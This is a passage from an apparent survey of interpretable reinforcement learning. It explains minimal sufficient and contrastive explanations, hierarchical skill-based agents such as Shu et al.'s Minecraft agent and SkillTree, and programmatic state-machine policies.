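For a tree, a simple procedure finds a minimal sufficient condition. It starts with all the facts on the path and checks them one at a time, dropping a fact if the remaining ones still rule out every path that ends in a different action. In the braking example, the only such path is "light not red, no obstacle close, drive on". The close obstacle rules out this path by itself, so the procedure drops the fact about the light and keeps the one about the obstacle. In Izza and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the procedure took a fraction of a second per tree on average.

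Finding the condition with the fewest facts is much harder. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) shows that the deletion procedure runs in polynomial time, but finding the smallest condition is NP-hard even for a decision tree, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

Conditions that fix the action in, say, 95% of cases can be shorter than those that always fix it, but Arenas and colleagues proved that even a minimal condition of this kind is hard to find. Deleting facts one at a time no longer works, because dropping more facts can make a condition more reliable. In one of their examples, three facts together fix the outcome. If any one of them is free to change, the outcome stays the same in only 50% of cases, but if all three are free, this rises to 62.5%. With a threshold of 62.5%, the procedure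 would keep all three facts when none is necessary. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) showed that even estimating the size of the smallest such condition is hard.

Decisions made by decision lists are harder to explain than those made by trees. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even one minimal sufficient condition for a list, unless P = NP. The difficulty arises because each rule inherits the condition that all earlier rules failed to apply. For example, a list can encode any set of constraints with a rule "IF this constraint fails THEN stop" for each one and a final "ELSE go". The agent goes in some situation only if all the constraints can hold at once, and deciding whether they can is a standard NP-complete problem. Rivest showed that lists are more compact than trees, but a reader or a program has to do more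 work to understand each decision.

In practice, computing these conditions is often feasible. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used a SAT solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy logical constraints, on 360 decision lists. It found every minimal sufficient condition for every example in the data, in under half an hour per list on a laptop. Most decisions had only one such condition, but in principle a decision can have many more. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) describes a family of trees in which a tree with just 19 tests has a decision with 512 minimal conditions of ten facts each, so showing a user only one leaves out the rest.

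### Asking when the agent does something

A person working with a robot may want to know when it generally takes a particular action, rather than why it did so once. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that answers such questions. They point out that even people who can read a robot's control code may struggle to find the parts relevant to their work with the robot. Their method works by observing the policy, so it applies to both hand-written code and neural networks.

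To answer "When do you do X?", the system goes through these steps:

1. Record the situations the agent gets into and the actions it takes.
2. Describe each situation with a fixed set of predicates.
3. Collect the descriptions of all situations in which the agent did X.
4. Simplify this collection into a short logical formula.
5. Put the formula into words with a template.

The fourth step uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a method for simplifying logical formulas. It merges descriptions that differ in only one predicate and drops that predicate. Suppose someone asks the key-and-door agent when it goes towards the key. With three predicates, two descriptions match: "no key, door not open, at the door" and "no key, door not open, not at the door". They differ only in whether the agent is at the door, so the answer is "when I am not holding the key and the door is not open". This is the full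 condition of the last rule without its redundant part, and the system can find it without access to the rules.

The answer depends on the predicates. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, tried the method on trained neural agents, with each feature marked as high or low. It produced no explanation for cart-pole and Mountain Car, because every combination of high and low values occurred in the recordings and the simplification left no condition that distinguished one action from another. For Lunar Lander, the explanations contained 57 conditions on average, and rules built from them predicted the agent's action only 43% of the time. Some conditions appeared under more than one action, because the method simplifies the situations for each action separately. The method did better on agents that adjust the tilt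 of mobile phone antennas, with 17 conditions and 72% accuracy.

Finer predicates would separate more situations, but the algorithm's running time can grow exponentially with the number of predicates. Terra and colleagues propose grouping similar situations into clusters and describing only the common ones. This gave an answer for cart-pole with about 14 conditions and 73% accuracy, but on Lunar Lander it was no more accurate than the original method. In a later test across all four tasks, increasing the number of levels per feature from two to five raised the clustering method's average accuracy from 75% to 80%.

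### Why this and not that?

People often ask why an agent took one action rather than another. One kind of answer is a *contrastive explanation*, a minimal set of facts such that changing only those facts can change the action.

An agent carrying the key to the door is not going to the goal because the door is closed, not opening the door because it hasn't reached it yet, and not going to the key because it already has it. An agent that has no key and is away from the door would need both to have the key and to be at the door before it opened the door.

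Contrastive explanations are easy to find in a decision tree. Each path that ends in a different action gives a list of the tests whose results would have to change, and any list that contains all of a shorter one is discarded. Izza and colleagues proved in 2022 that this method finds all the contrastive explanations. For a question about one particular alternative, only the paths that end in that action matter.

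Every sufficient condition shares at least one fact with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, one could make the contrastive changes without altering the sufficient condition, and the action would have to both change and stay the same. For example, the obstacle alone is enough to make the delivery robot wait, and so are the battery and the charger together. Making the robot move therefore requires clearing the path and either charging the battery or bringing the charger closer.

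Contrastive explanations also tend to be shorter. In Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's experiments, they averaged at most 2.8 facts on any dataset, while minimal sufficient conditions averaged up to 15.8. Even so, Saulières notes that contrastive explanations are under-represented in work on reinforcement learning.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) extends Hayes and Shah's approach to teams of agents that act independently. To explain why two agents are not doing a task, the method compares the current conditions with recorded cases in which the agents completed it, and finds the smallest difference. Because the agents share no clock, the recordings do not always show which of two tasks came first. The answers therefore distinguish what must happen from what may need to happen, as in "Task B may need to be completed".

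### Trigger and purpose

The main objection to all these explanations is that they give the trigger for an action but not its purpose or expected result. Saulières describes a scheme by Dazeley and colleagues that separates explanations of how an agent's perception affects its behaviour from explanations of how its choice of action affects the outcome. A rule belongs to the first group because it links a situation to an action without describing the result.

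A rule can predict an action without explaining its purpose. This is easy to miss in the key-and-door rules because everyone knows what keys are for. Verma and colleagues' program for Acrobot, "IF sensor 5 < −0.1357 THEN action 2", has no redundant conditions and predicts every action exactly, but a reader still cannot tell what action 2 is supposed to achieve. Similarly, a contrastive explanation can show that a different sensor reading would have led to action 0, but not whether action 0 would have worked out worse.

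In a list built like Nilsson's, a reader can infer the purpose of an action from the rules above it, but a list that an algorithm fits to a network need not have this structure. Boggess and colleagues' system can also report what the agents usually do after a given task, but not whether that was the purpose of the task.

A more direct reply is to name the sub-task the agent is carrying out. Puiutta and Veith consider Shu and colleagues' agents interpretable because the agents can use a learned skill only through a human instruction such as "stack blue". If the sub-task "open the door" is added to the third rule, the explanation becomes that the agent is going to the door to open it, and it can do so now because it has the key.

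## Dividing a task into named skills: Shu et al. (2017)

To explain that an agent is walking to a door in order to open it, an observer has to know that its current sub-task is "open the door". The observer can guess this from the agent's movements, but may be wrong. If the policy consists of separate skills, the program keeps track of which one is running, so nobody has to guess. Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent of this kind that moves coloured blocks in the video game Minecraft. It calls its skills with two-word instructions that anyone watching can read, such as "find blue".

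### The formal definition of a skill

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the technical term for a skill, *option*, and defined it by three components, ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- π, the option's policy, gives the probability of each action while the option is running.
- β, the termination condition, gives the probability that the option stops when the agent reaches a given state.

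For "open the door" in the key-and-door task, the initiation set I could contain every state in which the agent holds the key and the door is closed. The policy π would take the agent to the door and open it, and the termination probability β would be 1 once the door is open and 0 before that. Values of β between 0 and 1 make the option end at a random time. With β = 0.1 in every state, an option would last ten steps on average.

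The upper level of a hierarchical policy picks one of the options available in the current state and picks again when that option stops. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so the upper level can mix skills with single actions. Options can select other options, which allows more than two levels. An option can also have a time limit, so that when it stops depends on how long it has been running as well as on the state.

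Sutton and colleagues wanted to speed up learning and planning. In one experiment, the agent had to cross four rooms connected by hallways, and it had eight hand-built options that each led to a hallway. When the goal was in a hallway, a planning algorithm using these options had a complete plan after two rounds of calculation. With single moves, the plan after two rounds covered only the squares within two steps of the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent also needed single moves for the last stretch.

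An explanation of a policy that uses options may also need to name the current skill so that readers can predict the next action, as well as understand its purpose. Sutton and colleagues point out that the options for picking up and putting down an object may call for different actions in the same state. For example, a robot with its gripper around a cup might be about to lift it or let go. Rules about the current state can't predict which unless "the current option" is one of their predicates.

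The definition of an option doesn't include a name. A person can label an option "open the door", and the agent would behave the same way if the label were "option 7". In the Minecraft agent, however, the name is an input to the skill and affects what the agent does.

### Instructions, direct actions and the switch

The agent has 24 tasks, each combining one of four skills with one of six colours. "Find x" means walking up to a block of colour x, "get x" means picking one up, "put x" means putting one down, and "stack x" means stacking two blocks of that colour. The agent sees an 84 by 84 pixel image from its own viewpoint. It can move in four directions, turn left or right, and pick up or put down blocks.

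Shu and colleagues built four policies in stages. The first, π₀, can only find blocks, and it is a single neural network that turns the image and the instruction into an action. The next policy, π₁, can also pick blocks up, π₂ can also put them down, and π₃ can also stack them. Each policy after the first has four parts:

- The *base policy* is the complete policy from the previous stage.
- The *instruction policy* is a network that chooses a two-word instruction for the base policy.
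- The *direct policy* (the paper's term is "augmented flat policy") is a network that chooses one of the eight actions itself.
- The *switch policy* is a network that decides whether to use the base policy or the direct policy.

Let g be the instruction that a policy receives and g′ the instruction that it passes down. Let e be the output of the switch, which is 0 for the base policy and 1 for the direct policy. The probability of action a at stage k is then

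π_k(a|s, g) = π_{k−1}(a|s, g′)^(1−e) × π_direct(a|s, g)^e.

The exponents select one of the two factors, since any positive number to the power of 0 is 1. The Minecraft agent uses only the base policy when e is 0 and only the direct policy when e is 1, so the value of e shows which policy chose each move. BlendRL instead averages its neural and logic policies, so both can contribute to the same move.

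The direct policy is necessary because new tasks usually require something the old skills can't do. An agent that only knows how to find blocks will never pick one up. Shu and colleagues contrast this with earlier hierarchical policies, which typically had two levels and assumed that the predefined sub-tasks were enough for every task.

The instruction policy chooses the skill and the colour separately, and an instruction's probability is the product of the two words' probabilities. At the top level, it needs only 3 + 6 = 9 probabilities to cover 18 instructions. However, it can't link particular skills to particular colours. If it sometimes produced "find blue" and sometimes "get red", it would also sometimes produce "find red" and "get blue". This should rarely matter here, because each task involves only one colour.

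Once the agent calls a skill, the skill runs to its end before the level above chooses again. According to the paper's pseudocode, a skill ends when the environment returns a reward or penalty for the sub-task, or when time runs out. The agent may issue any instruction at any time, so there is no initiation set, but training penalises impossible instructions, such as one to find a block of a colour that isn't there.

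Sutton and colleagues showed that an agent can do better if it reconsiders at every step and interrupts an option when switching has a higher expected return. The Minecraft agent can't do this. It keeps following an instruction such as "find blue" even if the situation changes and another instruction would be better.

### A grammar of past successes

Sub-tasks have to happen in a sensible order, since an agent can't put down a block it hasn't picked up. Shu and colleagues therefore added a *stochastic temporal grammar*, a table of how often one choice immediately followed another in successful episodes. A choice consists of the switch's output and the instruction. Each task has its own table at each level.

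Before the agent decides between a skill and a direct action, it multiplies the switch's probabilities by those from the grammar and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(e) ∝ π_switch(e|s, g) × ρ(e|previous choice, g),

where ρ is the grammar's probability, added up over all instructions. At the first step, the agent uses a separate table of how successful episodes began.

As an invented example, suppose the switch gives a probability of 0.4 to using a skill and 0.6 to acting directly, while the grammar gives 0.8 and 0.2. The products are 0.32 and 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.44, gives about 0.73 for using a skill and 0.27 for acting directly. Acting directly was more likely under the switch alone, but using a skill becomes more likely once the grammar's record of past successes is included.

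The grammar also affects which instruction the agent issues. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 0.8 consists of 0.6 for "find blue" and 0.2 for "put blue", and that the instruction policy assigns the two equal probability. The agent then issues "find blue" with probability 0.75 and "put blue" with probability 0.25. The grammar does not affect which of the eight actions the direct policy chooses.

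At the start of training, the grammar gives all choices equal probability, so it has no effect. As successes accumulate, it steers the agent towards sequences that have worked before. This could trap the agent in the first successful sequence it finds, so Shu and colleagues made the top level choose at random 10% of the time at first, then reduced that share to zero.

The grammar is the only learned part of the agent that is a table a person could read. It contains frequencies rather than conditions, so a reader could learn from it that "find blue" usually comes after "get blue" when the task is to stack blue blocks, but not what in the current image makes "find blue" the right choice.

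### Training in two phases

Training begins with π₀, which learns to find blocks. Each later stage then has two phases.

In the first phase, the agent practises only tasks that its base policy can already do. At the first stage, for example, the new policy receives "find blue" and can succeed by passing "find blue" down to π₀. By doing this, it learns what each instruction does. The second phase begins when the average reward for the old tasks, over the latest 200 episodes of each, exceeds 0.9. This phase adds the new tasks, such as "get blue", and the agent learns when to issue an instruction and when to act directly.

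The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for an impossible instruction, and either one ends the episode. This reward doesn't require the agent to use instructions, so in principle it could learn to do everything with direct actions, leaving an observer with no instructions to read. The first phase and discounting both make this less likely. In the pseudocode, a call to a skill counts as one step at the level above, however many moves the skill takes. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, solving a task with a single call gives a return of 1, while solving it with ten direct actions gives about 0.63.

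The researchers used advantage actor-critic, a standard method that trains a policy alongside an estimate of the expected return. Training the switch, instruction and direct policies together was unstable, so they trained one at a time for 500 updates while keeping the other two fixed.

### "Stack blue" from top to bottom

Shu and colleagues use "stack blue" as their main example. The agent divides it up as follows:

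1. get blue
   - find blue
   - turn left (direct action)
2. find blue
3. put blue
   - put down (direct action)

*Thinking out Loud*, a blog post from Salesforce, where the researchers did the work, describes the three main steps. The agent finds and picks up one blue block, finds a second, and places the first on top of it. Both the paper and the blog post describe "get blue" as "find blue" followed by a left turn. Presumably the agent also has to use its "pick up" action, which neither mentions.

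The blog post also describes a video of the trained agent. The video shows the plan next to the game as the agent carries it out, with the top level's current instruction below the agent's view. A viewer who wonders why the agent is turning left can see from the plan that the turn is part of getting a blue block, which is part of stacking two of them.

The plan depends on the situation. In one of the paper's examples, the agent starts out facing the block it needs, so it skips the "find" instruction. In another, it issues the same "find" instruction twice in a row because the first attempt didn't finish. Salesforce explains that such repeats occur when a skill runs out of time and the higher level has learned to call it again. A viewer could easily misunderstand a repeated instruction, because the second "find blue" in "stack blue" refers to a different block, while in a plain repeat it means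 that the agent is still looking for the first one.

The agent also composes its plan while acting, choosing each instruction only after the previous skill has ended. While it is getting the first block, the later instructions don't exist yet, so the plan is of limited use as a forecast. Shu and colleagues mention predicting future actions as one use of the grammar, but they didn't measure how accurate such predictions would be.

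### The Minecraft results

The experiments took place in two rooms separated by a wall. Each episode began with the agent and randomly scattered blocks in the same room. The baseline was a *flat policy*, a single network that maps the image and the instruction directly to an action. It also started from the trained π₀.

On the "find" and "get" tasks, the hierarchical policy converged within 22,000 episodes, when the flat policy's average reward was still below 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Versions without the grammar or without the one-at-a-time training also converged in that time, but the full version finished the first phase significantly faster. On all 24 tasks, Shu and colleagues started every version from the same pretrained policy and compared only the second phase. The full version again learned fastest and ended with the highest reward, and its advantage was larger than on the simpler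 tasks. Leaving out the first phase of training slowed learning.

Another experiment tested whether the agents used colour. Shu and colleagues trained both kinds of policy on "get" tasks in rooms that contained only the target block, and both learned to succeed almost every time. When the rooms also contained other blocks, the hierarchical policy still succeeded in 94% of episodes, but the flat policy succeeded in only 29%.

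According to the researchers, the hierarchical policy inherited its knowledge of colours from π₀. A flat policy that starts from π₀ should have this knowledge too, but further training changes its whole network, and in a room with one block it can earn full reward while ignoring the colour. The hierarchical policy keeps π₀ unchanged and only has to pass it the right colour word.

The 94% success rate in a room full of other blocks is also the paper's best evidence that the instructions mean what they appear to mean, because it would be hard to explain if the colour word had no effect on which block the agent approached. A more direct test would be to replace "find blue" with "find red" halfway through an episode and see whether the agent changed course, but the paper doesn't include one.

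In the last experiment, the researchers removed the wall between the rooms and tested the policies in the larger space without retraining them. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes.

| Task | Hierarchical, small room | Flat, small room | Hierarchical, big room | Flat, big room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find x | 99.5 | 98.0 | 72.3 | 51.5 |
| Get x | 97.0 | 96.5 | 64.8 | 45.0 |
| Put x | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
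| Stack x | 95.5 | – | 61.3 | – |

The flat policy has no results on "stack" because it hadn't learned the full set of tasks reasonably well even after four days of training. On the other tasks, the two policies performed about equally well in the small room. Room size didn't affect performance on "put", probably because that task doesn't require a search.

Shu and colleagues attribute the hierarchical policy's lead in the big room mainly to its upper level, which keeps calling the same skill until the agent reaches the goal. A rough calculation supports this. If each attempt has a 51.5% chance of success, two independent attempts would succeed at least once about 76% of the time, so a single repeat could account for the whole lead on "find". The hierarchical agent may also have had more time, because the time limit at each level in the pseudocode counts a call as a single step, so an episode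 can contain many more moves than the limit suggests. The results are therefore only weak evidence that dividing the task into skills made the agent better at navigating.

### How much the instructions explain

The paper's abstract claims that the agent "can always provide a human-interpretable description of its choices". The argument is that the agent can use an old skill only by naming it, so each use leaves a readable record.

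This is an advantage over post-hoc explanations, because the displayed words "find blue" are the instruction that the lower level received, and they are part of the input that determines its next moves.

However, the instruction describes the goal set by the upper level, not what the lower level is doing. In the big room, the agent failed 28% of its "find" tasks. During those failures, the display could show "find blue" the whole time while the agent wandered or got stuck. The reward ties each name to its meaning in training, but a skill may not do what its name suggests in a new environment.

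"Always" is also too strong, because direct actions don't come with an instruction. The display can show that the agent turned left and which task the turn belongs to, but it includes no reason for turning left rather than right. The same is true of every move inside "find blue". These moves come from π₀, a neural network with three image-processing layers and a memory of earlier images. Most of the walking in these tasks is done to find a block, so the only explanation for most individual moves is "find blue".

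The upper levels aren't readable either, apart from the grammar. The plan shows that the agent chose "find blue" after "get blue". Unlike the key-and-door rules, it doesn't show what led to that choice or what would have changed it.

The names are clear because people chose them. Shu and colleagues chose finding, getting, putting and stacking as the skills, and had the agent learn them in that order. They expected other orders to lead to the same main conclusions. The agent worked out which of its existing skills to use for a new task, but it didn't invent any skills or names, so Salesforce's description of it as discovering the relations between skills without human input is true only in a narrow sense. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) points out that a person has to describe every task and define the skill for each training stage. Shu and colleagues acknowledge this and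 hoped to automate the choice of training stages. Four verbs are enough for moving blocks, but for many tasks nobody knows the useful sub-tasks in advance.

The direct evidence for interpretability is a figure with sample plans, which the researchers describe as typical. They didn't ask anyone to read the plans, predict the agent's next move or find a fault. This was common at the time. Puiutta and Veith found that only 5 of the 13 methods they reviewed had been evaluated for usefulness or user satisfaction, and this one was not one of the five. The sample plans show that the instructions are easy to read and change sensibly with the situation, but not how often a viewer would misread a repeated "find blue" or whether the plans would help someone notice that the agent was about to fail.

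*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems (not Molnar's textbook of the same name), cites the Minecraft agent as an example of a hierarchical policy, but concludes that no general, well-performing method was known for making a deep reinforcement learning agent's actions or intent transparent. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, still lists interpretable sub-goals as a research opportunity.

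Making the upper level readable too can explain the choice of sub-task. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026), a symbolic upper level chooses among neural skills based on the objects in the scene. It chooses again at every step, so the agent can drop a skill that no longer suits the situation.

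## Other ways to find, name and control skills

Shu and colleagues chose and named their agent's skills and set the order in which the agent learned them. Other methods need different kinds of help from people, and a reader learns different things from the sub-tasks each method produces.

| Source of the sub-tasks | What a person supplies | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of skill names | An ordered list for each task | The whole plan in advance |
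| Instructions in language | A set of instructions and a way to check each one | A sentence describing the current goal |
| Discovery from reward | The number of skills | Numbered skills, often very short |
| Segments of a trained network's behaviour | An interpretation of each segment | A map of what the network does, labelled afterwards |
| State machines | The permitted kinds of action and condition, and a simulator | Every action and every reason for switching |
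| A skill table with a decision tree | Recordings of varied behaviour | The reason for choosing a numbered skill |
| Labels from a language model | A list of true-or-false facts and a prompt | A label for what each skill changes |

### Names and instructions given in advance

In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) gave their agent a list of skill names for each task, which they called a *policy sketch*. These sketches are unrelated to the grammars that Verma and colleagues call sketches. In a crafting game, for example, the lists for making planks and making sticks both start with "get wood" and then send the agent to a crafting station. The agent has one network per skill name and runs the networks in the listed order. Each network can choose a "stop" action, which hands control to the next one.

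Nobody tells the agent what "get wood" means, and it earns a reward only for finishing the whole task. It learns a meaning for the name because the same network has to work in every task whose list includes "get wood". After training, the agent completed the crafting tasks 89% of the time, compared with 47% for an agent that had to discover its own skills.

A reader of the list knows the plan before the agent starts, whereas the Minecraft agent made its plan as it went. However, the list doesn't explain why the steps come in that order, and the boundaries between skills can be misleading. If the same skill followed "get wood" in every task, the "get wood" network could do part of that skill's job without losing any reward.

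*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) uses whole sentences to direct an agent that pushes coloured objects into arrangements. The agent's upper level picks one of 80 instructions (240 in a more varied setting), such as one asking for a cyan sphere to the right of a red ball. The lower level then has five steps to carry it out. During the lower level's training, a yes-or-no function checks whether the scene satisfies the instruction. If the agent misses its goal but happens to satisfy another instruction, the algorithm records the attempt as a success at that one.

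The trained lower level satisfied 21.5 instructions per 100-step episode, but only 6.3 when the researchers replaced each sentence with a code that had the same content without the word structure. Saulières notes that the method assumes the checking function is already available. The upper level also chooses again after five steps even if the lower level has not succeeded, so a displayed instruction may describe something that never happened.

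### Skills that arrive without names

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, had an agent learn its skills from reward alone, with a person choosing only how many there should be. Gradient descent adjusts both the actions within each skill and the probability that the skill stops in a given situation. The adjustment to stopping depends on

A(s, ω) = Q(s, ω) − V(s),

where Q is the expected return if the agent continues with skill ω in situation s, and V is the expected return if the upper level chooses afresh. When A is negative, training makes the skill more likely to stop there.

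When an agent had two skills in Seaquest, one came to specialise in moving up and the other in moving down. These are easy to label, but a reader can't tell from "up" why the submarine is rising, whether for air or for a diver.

The skills also tend to get shorter during training. If the upper level always picks the best skill, Q can't exceed V, so A = Q − V is never positive and training provides no incentive for a skill to last longer. Bacon and colleagues countered this by adding 0.01 to A, and *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) penalized the agent for switching skills.

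Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, measured how long skills last in a four-room maze. Without a switching cost, skills lasted 1.46 steps on average, so naming the current skill would explain little more than naming the current action. A cost that penalised short skills more heavily raised the average to 27 steps, but the agent then needed 69 steps to reach the goal instead of 27. Their proposed method sets the cost according to how much better the current skill is than the best alternative. Its skills lasted three steps, and the agent reached the goal in 19 steps.

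Longer skills are not necessarily meaningful. Ammoura and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the skills have specialised in recognisable sub-tasks. In an earlier experiment, *The Termination Critic* (2019) found that with a penalty for switching skills, stopping probabilities tended to settle at 0 or 1 in every state, so skills either never stopped or stopped immediately.

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) looked for skills in ordinary networks with no upper level. They recorded 120,000 situations from an Atari game and the activity of the 512 units in the network's last hidden layer. An algorithm clustered situations with similar activity, taking into account the moments just before and after each one. The researchers counted a move from one cluster to another as a skill. By looking at the game images in each cluster, they could describe the policies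 of networks trained on three games. They could also work out rules for when some segments began and ended.

These descriptions are post-hoc. The network never selects a skill, so nothing commits it to finishing the segment that it appears to be in.

### Leaving a parking space with a state machine

In all of these methods, a network chooses the individual actions. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies That Inductively Generalize*, Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) built policies in which a person can also read the rules for choosing actions. Each policy is a *state machine* with a small number of *modes*. Each mode has its own simple rule for acting, and each switch between modes has a readable condition. A mode works like a skill, and the conditions determine which skill is used, as the upper level of a hierarchical policy does.

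Their main example is a car parked between two others. It has to get out into the next lane, which takes several manoeuvres if the space is tight. The learned policy has three modes besides the start and the end:

| Mode | Speed | Steering | Condition for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forward and left | 2.4 | 0.35 | Gap in front ≤ 0.31: go to mode 2. Sideways position ≤ −1.13: go to mode 3 |
| 2. Backward and right | −2.0 | −0.09 | Gap behind ≤ 0.33: go to mode 1 |
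| 3. Forward and right | 1.6 | −0.35 | Angle ≤ 1.58: finish |

The car drives forward until it is close to the car in front, backs up until it is close to the car behind, and repeats this until it is far enough out of the space, then straightens up. The last threshold, 1.58 radians, is almost exactly a right angle, which in these coordinates means parallel to the lane.

If the car is reversing with plenty of room at both ends, that is because it came within 0.31 of the car in front and has not yet come within 0.33 of the one behind. This explains both the sub-task and the action, and it lets a reader predict when the car will next change direction.

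The current sensor readings may not be enough to determine the action, as with the robot gripper around the cup. The state machine stores its mode, which determines whether a car halfway between the other two should keep going forward or back. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that an ordinary decision tree could make the same distinction if its inputs included the agent's last action.

Gradient descent has trouble with the abrupt switches between modes, so Inala and colleagues used a teacher and a student. The teacher is an optimiser with a model of how the car moves, not a neural network. Training repeats three steps:

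1. For each of several starting positions, the optimiser finds a sequence of simple actions, with a duration for each, that gets the car out.
2. The student works out which parts of these sequences belong to the same mode, and looks for conditions that would trigger the switches at the right times.
3. The optimiser searches again, this time favouring sequences that the current state machine could produce.

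In one example with two starting positions, the student's rewards rose from −0.30 and −0.36 after the first round to −0.15 and −0.04 after the second, where 0 is perfect.

Inala and colleagues tested six control tasks, including parking, and needed at most four modes for any of them. On four tasks, the policies succeeded in every test run, even though conditions were outside the training range. The researchers also edited the parking policy by hand, which would be hard to do with a neural network. To improve how the car left the space, they raised the steering in mode 1 to its maximum of 0.5 and lowered both gap thresholds to 0.1.

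However, learning these policies is unreliable. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines on the parking task and tried each from 100 starting positions. On average, the state machines solved 26% of the training positions and 16% of the harder test positions, while neural policies solved 86% and 18%. Two of the 30 state machines solved every test position, which none of the 15 neural policies did.

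Inala and colleagues trained each method five times and reported the run that did best in training. If only 2 runs in 30 give a perfect policy, five runs will include at least one about 29% of the time, so their published policy may have come from a lucky run.

The method also needs a model of the task's physics, and the number of possible ways to connect the modes grows exponentially with the number of modes. Constant speeds and steering angles are enough for parking, but not for every task. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) replaces these constants with short, readable programs, one per mode, and then learns how to switch between them.

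### A decision tree over learned skills: SkillTree

Controlling a robot arm in a kitchen may require nine numbers at every step for hundreds of steps. A decision tree that chose those numbers directly would be enormous. In *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024), the tree instead chooses one of 8 or 16 skills, and a neural network controls the movements.

#### How the skills are learned

The method starts from recordings of a robot doing various things, not necessarily the task of interest. For the kitchen, there were 601 recordings, none of which completed more than three sub-tasks. The algorithm cuts the recordings into segments of equal length and trains three components together:

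- An *encoder* network turns each segment into a list of numbers, z.
- A *skill table* contains K such lists, e₁ to e_K. The algorithm replaces z with the nearest entry in the table, whose number is k = arg min ‖z − eⱼ‖ over all j.
- A *decoder* network receives the current situation and the chosen entry, and tries to reproduce the recorded action.

Training moves the table entries and the encoder's outputs towards each other. The table has only 16 entries for thousands of segments, so each entry has to represent many segments, and the decoder works best if those segments are similar. After training, the algorithm discards the encoder, and the decoder can carry out any skill in the table when given that skill's entry.

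#### How the tree chooses among them

The upper level is a soft decision tree, which gradient descent can train. It chooses a skill based on the current situation, at fixed intervals of steps. The method first trains a tree of the same shape to predict which skill comes next in the recordings, and this *skill prior* is the starting point for the upper level.

Training on the actual task then maximises

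expected return − α × (difference between the tree's choices and the prior's),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Without this guidance, the robot would try skills at random and rarely earn a reward. The decoder stays fixed during this stage, but the table entries can still change. A skill may therefore behave differently afterwards from the segments that originally defined it.

The last stage turns the soft tree into an ordinary one. Wen and colleagues ran the soft tree 1,000 times, kept only the runs that completed enough sub-tasks, and used CART to fit a tree to the skill choices in those runs. They limited the new tree to six tests per path, which allows at most 64 end points.

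#### Results on robot tasks

The tests used simulated robot arms. In the first kitchen task, the robot had to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a burner and switch on a light, in that order. The second kitchen task had a different set of four sub-tasks. CALVIN involved a drawer, a light bulb, a slider and an LED. In the office task, the robot had to put objects into containers. The table shows how many sub-tasks each method completed on average.

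| Method | Kitchen 1 | Kitchen 2 | CALVIN | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network choosing among continuous skills | 3.08 | 2.82 | 2.77 | 1.48 |
| Network choosing from a skill table | 2.97 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 1.69 |
| Tree choosing movements directly | 2.11 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| SkillTree, soft | 2.90 | 2.58 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| SkillTree, ordinary tree | 3.25 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The tree that chose movements directly had between 949 and 998 end points and did much worse than SkillTree, which had 64. The fairest way to measure how readability affects performance is to compare the soft tree with the network that also chose from a skill table. The network did slightly better on two tasks and the tree did better on the other two, so replacing the upper-level network with a tree reduced performance little or not at all.

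The ordinary tree did best on three of the four tasks, partly because it learned only from successful runs. When it also learned from failed runs, it completed an average of 2.42 sub-tasks on CALVIN instead of 3.00. Its lead on the first kitchen task was small compared with the standard deviation of 0.70. On CALVIN the standard deviation was zero, so the robot completed exactly three of the four sub-tasks every time.

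For the first kitchen task, Wen and colleagues also fitted a tree with at most three tests per path, and so at most eight leaves. It still completed 3.03 sub-tasks on average. Half of the 60 numbers in the robot's input are task settings that don't depend on what is happening, and the tree used none of them.

#### What an end point means

A path through this tree might be "IF the kettle is still in its original position AND the arm is to the left THEN run skill 7". A reader can check why the robot chose skill 7 and what would have made it choose another, which the Minecraft agent's instructions don't show. But "skill 7" is a row of numbers that a network turns into movements, and it has no meaning by itself. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the lower level remains unexplained.

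To find out what the skills do, the researchers forced the robot to use one skill for a whole episode and recorded how often it completed each sub-task. The skills differed in which sub-tasks they completed, though one skill could complete several. The researchers also plotted the tree's choices in an episode where the robot completed all four sub-tasks. The tree often picked the same skill many times in a row while the robot worked on one sub-task, so a single call to a skill may cover only part of a sub-task.

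### Sub-tasks from a language model

A language model can supply the missing names, or propose the sub-tasks in the first place. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure*, describing goals in words was the most widespread way of defining skills in language-model agents in 2025. In its simplest form, a person prompts the model to state a goal g, and the same model then chooses the actions:

π(a|s) = LLM(a|s, g).

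*HiPER* (2026) trains such an agent with separate policies for deciding whether to keep the current sub-goal, stating a new one and choosing the action. *SCOPE* (2025) uses the language model only once, to teach a smaller planner.

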